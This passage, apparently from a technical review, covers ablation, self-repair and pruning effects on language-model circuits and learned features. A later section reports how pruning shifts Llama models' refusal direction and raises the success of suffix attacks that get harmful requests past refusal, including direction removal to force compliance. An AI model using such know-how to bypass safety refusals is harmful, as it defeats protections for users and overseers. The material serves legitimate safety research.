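Restoring one unit in a run where both are off has the opposite weakness to deleting one, because it can miss an AND gate's inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring either unit is enough to turn on an OR gate, but restoring one unit of an AND gate does nothing while the other is off. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that a greedy search based on restoring units finds at most one of the AND gate's two inputs.

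Averaging over inputs can hide the difference between the gates. If $A$ and $B$ are each on half the time, independently, deleting $A$ changes the OR gate's output on the quarter of inputs where only $A$ is on, and the AND gate's output on the quarter where both are on. The average effect is the same, so we can distinguish the gates only by looking at which inputs the deletion affects.

If two cancelling units get their values separately, as in the third row of the table, deleting either one alone changes the output. Deleting both is misleading because the output stays at 0. In the last row, $B$ gets its value from $A$. Deleting $A$ also removes $B$'s response to it, so the output doesn't change, even though $A$ directly adds 1 to it. $A$ therefore has no net effect on this network, but it would have one if $B$ were later pruned.

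### Self-repair in language models

Language models contain a lot of this. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenters ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute from the altered values.

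For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though deletion also removes input that later layers use. When McGrath and colleagues resampled attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They called this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it by less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

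Earlier researchers had suspected that networks develop backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off units at random and so would reward a network for having them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent might itself occasionally break components, with much the same effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, deleted single attention heads rather than whole layers and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in later layers across several model families. On average it only partly offset the deletion,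 but it varied so much from token to token that deleting a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

Some of the repair didn't involve any later head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalization. Deleting a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by the smaller size leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and deleting the head makes the rest 2% larger. The new logit is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for about 30% of the repair, though they regard the figure as only a rough indication.

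More of the repair came from later neurons that had been partly cancelling the head, as $B$ cancels $A$ in the last row of the table. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, deleting the head removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only 0.3. A few neurons did much of this repair on any given token, but which neurons did it varied between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

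### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values towards their values for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of various later components to the verdict at each step.

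They call the size of this change the dose, $\lambda$, where $+1$ is the normal activation, $-1$ is the activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. Between $+1$ and $-1$, a later component's contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components that the neurons could influence. It was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights because they contribute more to the verdict as the main signal gets weaker. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. On this account, the counterweights already respond to a unit before an experimenter deletes it, and they respond in the same way when its signal disappears, so the deletion switches nothing on.

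The dose gives another reason to distrust zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Setting the neuron to 2, the halfway value, removes the signal. Setting it to 0 on the true statement is a dose of −2, which inserts a signal for "false" twice as strong as the real one.

A dormant backup could also produce a negative slope, because it would contribute nothing normally and steadily more as the signal fades. Better evidence for a standing counterweight is that the component works against the verdict in the undisturbed model. The clearest example in each of the four models did this, but some other components had no measurable effect before the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose components whose output visibly promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ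 for other tasks or components.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that supply the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found both reduced suppression and other kinds of compensation. Deleting ten of these heads in GPT-2 XL caused 0.97 logits of compensation. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and increased contributions from the remaining heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51. Normalization accounted for most of the rest.

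The amount of repair also depended on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues removed enough heads from each of six Pythia models to reduce direct support for the right name by 0.5 logits. The right name's lead over the wrong one rose by 0.05 logits in the smallest model (410 million parameters) and fell by about 0.38 in the largest (12 billion). Suppression had been lowering support for the right name by 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so there was much less suppression to lift in the large model.

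The large model still had backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues prevented the main ones from responding, the damage grew by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining heads had been only 0.07 logits, possibly because many heads responded in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues also pruned half the attention heads. When this removed the most important name-supplying heads, larger models repaired less of the damage, but with more typical selections the amount repaired showed no steady trend with model size. A head that looks dispensable in a small model may therefore be needed in a larger model of the same design.

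### Deleting units together

Joint deletion is the obvious reply to redundancy. The OR gate gives itself away as soon as someone deletes both units. More generally, if $\delta_A$, $\delta_B$ and $\delta_{AB}$ are the damage from deleting $A$, $B$ and both, the interaction between the two units is

$$I_{AB} = \delta_{AB} - \delta_A - \delta_B$$

When both inputs are 1, the effect of deleting both units minus the effects of deleting each alone is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ for the OR gate and $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ for the AND gate, so this difference distinguishes redundancy from joint dependence.

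Large positive interactions do occur. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that deleting the three main name-supplying heads of GPT-2 small changes the right name's lead, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Deleting them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times the total damage of all the separate deletions. The effect can be larger in image models. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Removing every block of one type did between 3.7 and 8.4 times the total damage of the single removals.

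There are usually too many combinations of units to test them all. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Deleting every pair in turn is feasible, but it would still miss a job that any one of three heads could do.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this computation by starting from a set of units already believed to be important. They measure the effect of deleting each other unit twice, once with that set intact and once with it removed, and look for units whose effect grows when the set is removed. This takes about two tests per unit, and the growth includes interactions of every order between the unit and the removed set. On GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

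They also prove that some step like this is necessary. A completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-deletion effect as a unit that does nothing, so no score based on those three can tell them apart. But their method finds only the backups of the set it starts with. When they started from other sets of three heads whose deletion did similar damage, it ranked the known backups no better than chance.

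A unit's Shapley value is the additional damage from deleting it, averaged over every order in which the units could be deleted. In the OR gate, the first deletion does no damage and the second does all of it, so each unit gets a value of ½. This corrects the impression that both are useless. In the AND gate, the first deletion does all the damage and the second does none, but each unit again gets ½. Shapley values therefore divide the credit fairly but don't show whether the units are substitutes or depend on each other.

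Li and Janson point out that this kind of averaging can use any inserted value, including the optimal constant. An exact calculation needs every subset of units, so for real models researchers have to estimate the average from a sample of subsets. Many of those subsets lack a large share of the units, and a network missing that many may work quite differently from the one we wanted to explain.

### From great damage to a meaningful mechanism

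If deleting a unit does great harm, that also doesn't reliably show that the unit carries a meaningful mechanism. In the first example, the nearly constant third unit looked indispensable under zero ablation, yet adding a number to the output's bias could replace it.

A constant unit can also matter by keeping other activations in range. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, a signal $s$ and a 4 that one unit writes on every input. The network divides both by the vector's length and answers "yes" if the result for $s$ is above 0.5. When $s$ is 3, the length is 5 and the result is 0.6, so the answer is "yes". When $s$ is 1, the result is 0.24 and the answer is "no". If we set the constant unit to zero, the result is 1 for every positive $s$, so the network answers "yes" for all of them.

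This unit is part of the mechanism, because without it the network would respond the same way to large and small signals. But it carries no information about the input, so a search for the input property it represents would find nothing. Mean ablation of either this unit or the previous one would leave its network almost unchanged. If zero ablation of a unit does great harm and mean ablation does little, this suggests that the network depends on the unit's usual level and not on its variation.

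Some places in a network are also fragile, so almost any disturbance there does harm. Kousar and Zia tested for this by comparing each mean ablation with a shuffled version. Mean ablation adds a vector to the residual stream, equal to the block's mean output minus its actual output. The shuffled version adds the same vector with its entries in a different order, so the disturbance has the same size and location but no longer matches what the block computed.

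In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and a shuffled disturbance of the same size lowered it by almost exactly as much. A ranking of these blocks by damage would therefore mostly reflect how sensitive each position is. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled disturbance did, so the content of some blocks clearly mattered. Content also mattered in MambaVision when all the blocks of one type were removed together, which did far more harm than shuffled disturbances of the same size.

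### Critical, neutral and detrimental neurons

Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, built a pruning method on single deletions. They cut a neuron's outgoing connections, which amounts to zero ablation, and compare the probability that the network gives to the correct class before and after. If $p(x)$ is that probability for image $x$ and $p^*(x)$ is the probability after the cut, the neuron's causal effect over $M$ images is

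$$\xi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_x \frac{p^*(x) - p(x)}{p(x)}$$

They then run a paired t-test for each class, usually on 128 images, to check whether the change is significant at the 5% level. A neuron is neutral if no class shows a significant change. If at least one class does, the neuron is critical when $\xi$ is negative and detrimental when $\xi$ is positive.

| Network | Critical | Neutral | Detrimental |
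|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 1.5% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.5% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.4% | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Vision transformer | 44.6% | 32.3% | 23.2% |

C-SWAP works backwards from the output layer. It removes each neutral or detrimental neuron as soon as it finds one, then tests the next neuron in the pruned network. It removes critical neurons only if the user wants a still smaller network. This method removed up to half of ResNet-18's parameters without retraining or loss of accuracy.

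Alternating between testing and pruning is a sensible response to redundancy, because once one of two duplicate neurons is removed, the other should test as critical and be kept. The alternation also accounts for much of C-SWAP's success. Bauvin and colleagues tried a version that scored every neuron once, with the same causal measure, and then removed the lowest-scoring ones. This version averaged 39.7 over the four networks on their summary of accuracy across all levels of pruning, about the same as several existing methods, while C-SWAP averaged 67.5.

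The label "critical" means only that removing the neuron, at that stage of pruning, detectably changed the results for at least one class and lowered the correct class's probability on average. If two neurons are duplicates, which one is labeled critical depends on which is tested first. Bauvin and colleagues found that the order of testing within a layer hardly affected accuracy, but different orders may still have left different neurons in the network. Because the test is a zero ablation, a neuron that only supplies a constant can also count as critical.

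A statistically significant effect is also not necessarily an important one. With 128 images, an average change of less than a fifth of its standard deviation can be significant. The networks in the table had ten classes each, so if the ten tests were independent, a neuron with no average effect on any class would still have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Bauvin and colleagues accept these false alarms to avoid losing neurons that matter to only one class. Labeling a neuron "critical" on this basis is therefore cautious when pruning, but it is weak evidence for explaining what the neuron does.

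The label "detrimental" needs even more care, because $\xi$ averages relative changes. Suppose that cutting a neuron lowers the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 on nine images and raises it from 0.01 to 0.05 on a tenth image. The nine images contribute −0.33 each and the tenth contributes +4, so $\xi$ is +0.1 and the neuron counts as detrimental, even though it helped on nine of the ten images.

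A neuron can also lower the correct answer's probability as part of how the network normally works, as the heads that suppressed the right name in the Pythia models did. A rule like C-SWAP's would probably class those heads as detrimental, but in the smallest model they were the main reason that deleting other heads did so little damage.

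## What pruning does to behaviour and to known circuits

Compressed language models often match the original's accuracy while giving different answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these changes flips. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of questions that flipped was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons accuracy was exactly the same, but 128 of those pairs still got different questions right. (The cases Singh describes in detail involve quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits instead of removing them.)

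An answer can flip even if the model still works the same way. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates the number of flips to the number of answers with a margin close to zero. As in Asiaee's bound, a small error anywhere in the network is enough to change such an answer.

### Pruned image classifiers

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for the classes and images that pruning harms most. They trained 30 networks at each sparsity on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and removed the smallest weights during training. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, and an image as affected if the most common prediction among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among 30 unpruned networks.

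| Sparsity | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

At the 5% significance level, chance alone would make about 50 classes look affected, so the 68 at 30% sparsity mean little, but 637 is far too many to be chance. Some of the affected images also reflect ordinary disagreement between separately trained groups. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers hardly changed accuracy, yet it produced 2,019 affected images.

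The affected images were already harder for unpruned networks, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. Among affected images, 43.6% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning also made the networks more fragile. At 90% sparsity, their accuracy on images with one type of artificial noise was 40% lower, in relative terms, than that of unpruned networks.

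Hooker and colleagues trained their pruned networks from scratch, so their results can't show what happens to the computation of one particular network. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, followed particular networks through repeated pruning and retraining. They measured how much of a network they could remove before its accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. They could remove 84.9% of the weights from ResNet-20, a small image classifier, when they tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but only 66.7% on average when the test images were corrupted by blur, noise, fog or other effects. The removable share fell from 98.0% to 80.9% for VGG-16, but only from 98.0% to 95.7% for a wide ResNet. With enough random noise in the images, they could remove almost nothing from ResNet-20. Retraining on images with nine of the corruptions closed much of the gap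 between ordinary and corrupted images, though some of the corruptions left out of retraining still limited pruning.

The same paper has some of the better evidence that retraining keeps part of the original function. For each of 2,000 images, Liebenwein and colleagues found the 10% of pixels that best supported the original network's prediction. Networks pruned from the original could classify the image confidently from those pixels alone, but a separately trained network could not. On noisy images, the pruned networks also agreed with the original more often than the separately trained network did. These tests change only the input, so they compare the networks' functions and not their mechanisms.

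*A Winning Hand* (2021) reports that compression can make image classifiers more robust to corrupted images, which complicates earlier findings that pruned networks are fragile. The original network must be large enough, and the pruning method must be designed to find "lottery tickets", sparse subnetworks that train well on their own.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

It is easier to tell whether pruning has changed a mechanism when researchers have already worked out how that mechanism operates. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this circuit, and several of the head-deletion experiments in the previous section used the same task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect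 object, and not "John", the subject. GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that do something like this. A head attends to a token when it draws information from that token.

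| Class of heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first mention |
| Duplicate Token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | Signal the repetition by another route, using the Previous Token heads' output |
| S-Inhibition | Steer the Name Movers away from the subject |
| Name Mover | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
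| Negative Name Mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

They found these roles by path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. For example, when they replaced what the S-Inhibition heads send to the Name Movers with values from a sentence containing three different names, the Name Movers attended more to "John".

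When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the right name's lead. But the circuit isn't a complete account. Deleting the Name Movers reduces the lead by only 5%, because of self-repair. A search for awkward cases also found sets of heads whose deletion affected the circuit and the whole model differently, by up to 3.09 logits. More importantly for what follows, Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running and didn't study their part in the task. The model can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is deleted.

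### Twelve pruned copies of GPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, used this circuit to see what pruning damages. They removed either attention heads or MLP neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random, at sparsities of 30%, 50% and 70%, which produced twelve models. They did not retrain any of them. A head's magnitude was the norm of its query weights, which help determine where it attends, and a neuron's was the norm of its incoming weights. They tested each model on 300 sentences with two names and measured its perplexity on simple children's stories.

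| Removed | Sparsity | Right name's lead | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2.94 | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| Heads, by magnitude | 30% | 0.20 | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| | 50% | −0.20 | 45.7% | 41.2 |
| | 70% | −0.11 | 47.9% | 83.8 |
| Heads, at random | 30% | −0.71 | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| | 50% | −0.59 | 31.0% | 140.7 |
| | 70% | −0.24 | 41.6% | 538.4 |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 30% | −2.48 | 17.7% | 74.6 |
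| | 50% | −1.32 | 33.7% | 262.3 |
| | 70% | −0.69 | 42.2% | 18,934 |
| Neurons, at random | 30% | −0.90 | 35.6% | 102.1 |
| | 50% | −0.50 | 38.2% | 300.5 |
| | 70% | −0.04 | 47.9% | 1,126 |

A coin toss between the two names would be right half the time, and none of the twelve models did clearly better than that.

To see what had happened to the circuit, Faumi and Sumanathilaka used direct logit attribution, which divides the right name's lead into the direct effects of the individual components. If head $h$ adds the vector $o_h$ at the last token, its share of the lead is

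$$(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})\cdot \mathrm{LN}(o_h)$$

$u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the vectors that turn the stream into the two names' logits, and LN is the final normalization, with the scale computed from the whole stream. In the intact model, the Name Movers contributed +3.58, the Negative Name Movers −2.09, the Backup Name Movers +0.43 and the S-Inhibition heads +0.38. These figures include only direct effects, so Duplicate Token heads score nearly zero even though the Name Movers depend on their signal.

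### A circuit removed

When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed half the heads by magnitude, the contributions of the Name Movers, Negative Name Movers and Backup Name Movers all fell to zero because pruning had removed those heads. They say the same of the S-Inhibition heads, but their results table lists these at −7.1% of their original contribution. The circuit's output heads apparently have small query weights, so this kind of pruning removes them early. At 30% sparsity, it had removed 10 of the circuit's 26 heads.

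The model still chose the right name in 45.7% of 300 sentences. That is less than half and within the range expected from guessing, so there is no surviving ability to explain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka nonetheless attribute the result to other parts of the model that happen to favour the right name "on most sentences".

### A circuit reversed

Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in place with their weights unchanged, but the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one in more than four out of five sentences. The Name Movers' contribution fell from +3.58 to −1.10, and the Backup Name Movers' from +0.43 to −0.51.

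Two Name Movers went wrong by attending mostly to the subject instead of the right name. L9H6 (head 6 of layer 9) gave 65% of its attention to the subject and 5% to the right name, while L9H9 gave them 60% and 12%. Wang and colleagues found that the Name Movers in the intact model gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. The two heads probably still copied whichever name they attended to.

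The Negative Name Movers fit this explanation better than Faumi and Sumanathilaka recognize. The two report that these heads retained −23% of their original contribution, and count that as further harm. But the original contribution was −2.09, so the new one is +0.48, which favours the right name. We should expect this change from heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to, once they attend to the subject.

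The reversal also extends beyond the circuit. After pruning, the four classes of heads with reported contributions add up to about −1.05, whereas the right name's lead was −2.48. The other −1.4 must come from the rest of the model, which had favoured the right name by about 0.65 before pruning. (This assumes that the contributions add up to the lead, as the method is meant to ensure.)

Part of the cause is probably a weaker signal from the S-Inhibition heads, which kept only 21% of their direct contribution. Wang and colleagues had found that disrupting this signal shifts the Name Movers' attention towards the subject. A more direct test would be to copy the S-Inhibition heads' activations from the original GPT-2 into the pruned one and check whether attention returned to the right name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's patching experiments copied activations only between two sentences within the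 same model.

Contributions also reversed when Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the heads at random instead of pruning neurons. The Backup Name Movers' contribution fell to −60% of its original value, and the Name Movers' to −9%. Random selection spares more of the output heads than magnitude selection does, but removes some of the earlier heads that guide them. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that reversal occurs when the Name Movers survive but lose the information they rely on, which seems plausible.

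More pruning weakened the reversal. Accuracy rose from 17.7% at 30% sparsity to 42.2% with 70% of the neurons removed. A model that couldn't tell the names apart at all would score about 50%, so this rise isn't a recovery. The perplexity of the model pruned by 70% was 18,934, which confirms that it was almost useless.

### Perplexity and the reversed circuit

Faumi and Sumanathilaka emphasise one comparison. At 30% sparsity, the model with the reversed circuit had a perplexity of 74.6, and the model with randomly removed heads had 140.1. The first model is therefore less damaged by this measure, but it scored 17.7% on the names, compared with 36.4% for the second.

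This shows that perplexity can rank two models in the wrong order for a particular task. It averages over every token in ordinary text, and few of those tokens require a choice between two names. But the second model was also below chance, and both perplexities were far above the original's 11.5, so either measure would have shown that pruning had damaged the model.

Accuracy reveals the reversal on this task, although they write that accuracy hides it. It falls from 94.8% to 17.7%, and a score so far below 50% is a sign of a systematic error. A check that only confirmed the 26 heads were still present would not have detected the reversal, nor would an accuracy test on an unrelated task that the pruned model could still do.

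### Which neurons were removed?

A more serious problem is that the paper's explanation for the reversal contradicts its description of the method. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say that magnitude pruning removed the largest neurons, which encoded the names and positions that the heads needed, but they describe the method as removing the neurons with the smallest norms.

The description of the method seems right, because at 30% and 50% sparsity, removing neurons by magnitude raised perplexity less than removing them at random. That would be surprising if the largest neurons had been removed. If the description is right, the attention measurements still stand, but the reason for the change in attention is unknown.

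A neuron with small incoming weights can still matter a lot if later layers depend on its constant value, as with the third unit in the first example. Faumi and Sumanathilaka set pruned neurons to zero without moving their average outputs into a bias, and they score neurons without considering outgoing weights. Some of the damage may therefore come from the missing constants. Repeating the experiment with the averages restored would be an easy way to check.

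### The Greater-Than circuit

Faumi and Sumanathilaka then tested the same twelve models on a second task with a known circuit. GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found that several attention heads in layers 5 to 9 pass on the start year, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then raise the probability of later years.

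To test this circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran the rest of the model on sentences whose start year ended in 01. The intact model gave valid years 81.7 percentage points more total probability than invalid ones, and the gap was still 72.7 points when only the circuit received the real year. When they swapped the inputs, so that everything except the circuit received the real year, invalid years had 36.6 points more probability than valid ones.

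MLP layers do the main work here, so removing neurons ought to be worse than removing heads. It was. The original model's accuracy was 94.0%, and the pruned models had these accuracies:

| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, by magnitude | 66.1% | 53.5% | 17.7% |
| Heads, at random | 49.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neurons, at random | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

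The model with 30% of its heads pruned by magnitude still got this task right about two-thirds of the time, though it did no better than chance on the names. A pruned model can therefore keep much of one ability and lose another, depending on which components each ability needs.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka go further and conclude that the type of component, rather than the sparsity, determines how a circuit fails. But under magnitude pruning of heads, accuracy on the years fell from 66% to 18% as sparsity increased. The comparison between types is also uneven, because GPT-2's MLP layers contain about twice as many weights as its attention layers, so pruning 30% of the neurons removes many more weights than pruning 30% of the heads.

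Their evidence about individual heads on this task is weaker still. They attribute a six-head circuit to Hanna and colleagues, but only two of those heads, L0H1 and L9H1, are in the circuit Hanna and colleagues found. The accuracy figures don't depend on which heads they listed.

### Damage on this scale

The study covers one small model with one random seed. Each random condition is a single draw of heads, and another draw might well have removed different parts of the circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that larger models have more redundancy and that retraining might repair the failures.

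The size of the damage limits the conclusions even more. The experiment was meant to test whether a model can keep its behaviour while its internal computation changes. On the name task, all twelve models lost the behaviour, and on the other task even the best fell from 94% to 66%. So the study shows two ways a circuit can break, but it doesn't show a mechanism changing while behaviour stays intact. Looking for that would require pruning lightly enough that the model still chooses the right name, then checking whether it responds to interventions on its heads as the original does.

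### A smaller model after retraining

The developers of DistilGPT-2 copied every other layer of the twelve-layer GPT-2 and trained the resulting six-layer model to imitate GPT-2's predictions, a process called distillation. This is close to pruning whole layers and retraining. In *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested DistilGPT-2 on the same two tasks.

It chose the right name in only 35.2% of sentences, which is below chance, so retraining hadn't prevented a preference for the wrong name. None of its heads attended selectively to the right name the way the Name Movers do. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the model may favour the name that appears more often, which in these sentences is always the subject, but they haven't tested this. A bias towards the more frequent name might also contribute to the reversal in the pruned models.

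DistilGPT-2 did much better on the year task, with an accuracy of 87.3% against the original's 94.0%. Its head L4H1 had attention patterns very similar to those of L9H1 in the original, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the smaller model moving a mechanism into an earlier layer. A simpler explanation may be that L4H1 is the original head in a new position, since both are head 1 of their layer and DistilGPT-2 began with copied layers. Similar attention is also only partial evidence of a shared mechanism, because two heads can attend to the same token and pass on different information.

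### Refusal in larger pruned models

Most evidence from larger models comes from work on refusal, which means declining harmful requests. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied chat versions of Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion). They pruned half the weights, using Wanda or magnitude pruning, and did not retrain.

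Earlier researchers had found that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in many models. To find it, one subtracts the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Chhabra and Khalili did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the refusal direction that did best on two tests: removing it from the residual stream should make the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. In every compressed model they found a direction that passed both tests, so refusal still depended on a single direction after pruning.

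The direction was often different from the original, though. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two (1 means identical) and the share of harmful requests that got past refusal when an attacker added a suffix designed for that purpose. Wanda's calibration sample was either harmful requests with refusals or general instructions.

| Model | Pruning method | Cosine similarity | Successful attacks |
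|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | None | – | 9% |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, refusal text | 0.35 | 13% |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, general text | 0.54 | 24% |
| Llama-2 | Magnitude | 0.34 | 35% |
| Llama-3 | None | – | 1% |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, refusal text | 0.73 | 4% |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, general text | 0.90 | 13% |

Quantized versions of the same models had similarities of at least 0.99. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the change in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones.

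The table gives some reason to doubt this, because among the Wanda versions of each model, the one whose direction was closer to the original's was also easier to attack. The sample text seems to have mattered more than the direction.

The similarities may also be low partly because the directions came from different layers and token positions. The best direction for the original Llama-2 was at layer 14 and the last token. For its three pruned versions it was four tokens earlier, and for two of them it was at layer 12. Directions from different layers or positions could differ even within one unpruned model. Llama-3 with general text was the only pruned model whose direction came from the same layer and position as the original's, and it had the highest similarity, 0.90. Comparing directions at a fixed layer and position would separate a change in the direction itself from a change in where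 the best direction was found.

Chhabra and Khalili's proposed repair is more informative about the mechanism. They took the refusal direction from the original model and slightly amplified it in the weights of one layer of the pruned model. For Llama-2 pruned with general text, this cut the success rate of the suffix attack by 41%, with little change in performance on ordinary tasks. Later layers probably still respond to the original direction, since otherwise amplifying it should not have helped. A comparison with random directions would make the case stronger.

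A pruning method can also protect refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes one that tries to preserve the circuits responsible for it. With 30% of Llama-2 pruned, the method distinguished requests to refuse from requests to accept with 74.1% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for the method it modifies. It wrongly accepted 21.6% of harmful requests, down from 35.3%. Better refusal doesn't by itself show that the protected circuits still work as they did.

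## What pruning does to learned features

The refusal direction is a single feature. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can compare thousands of features before and after pruning. They can ask whether an SAE trained on the pruned model finds the same features, whether an SAE trained on the original model still describes the pruned model, and whether the remaining features still affect the output in the same way. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others.

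An SAE encodes an activation vector $x$ as the activations $z_i$ of a few features, then decodes them into an approximation of $x$:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant. The difference $x - \hat x$ is the SAE's error.

### Matching features before and after pruning

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained SAEs on three language models with one or two billion parameters, before and after pruning. They removed between 20% and 60% of the weights, by magnitude or with Wanda, and did not retrain the models. Each SAE took the residual stream at a middle layer as input and used 64 features per token. They counted a feature of the original model as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

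| Model | Sparsity | Survival, magnitude | Survival, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60% | 1.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% |

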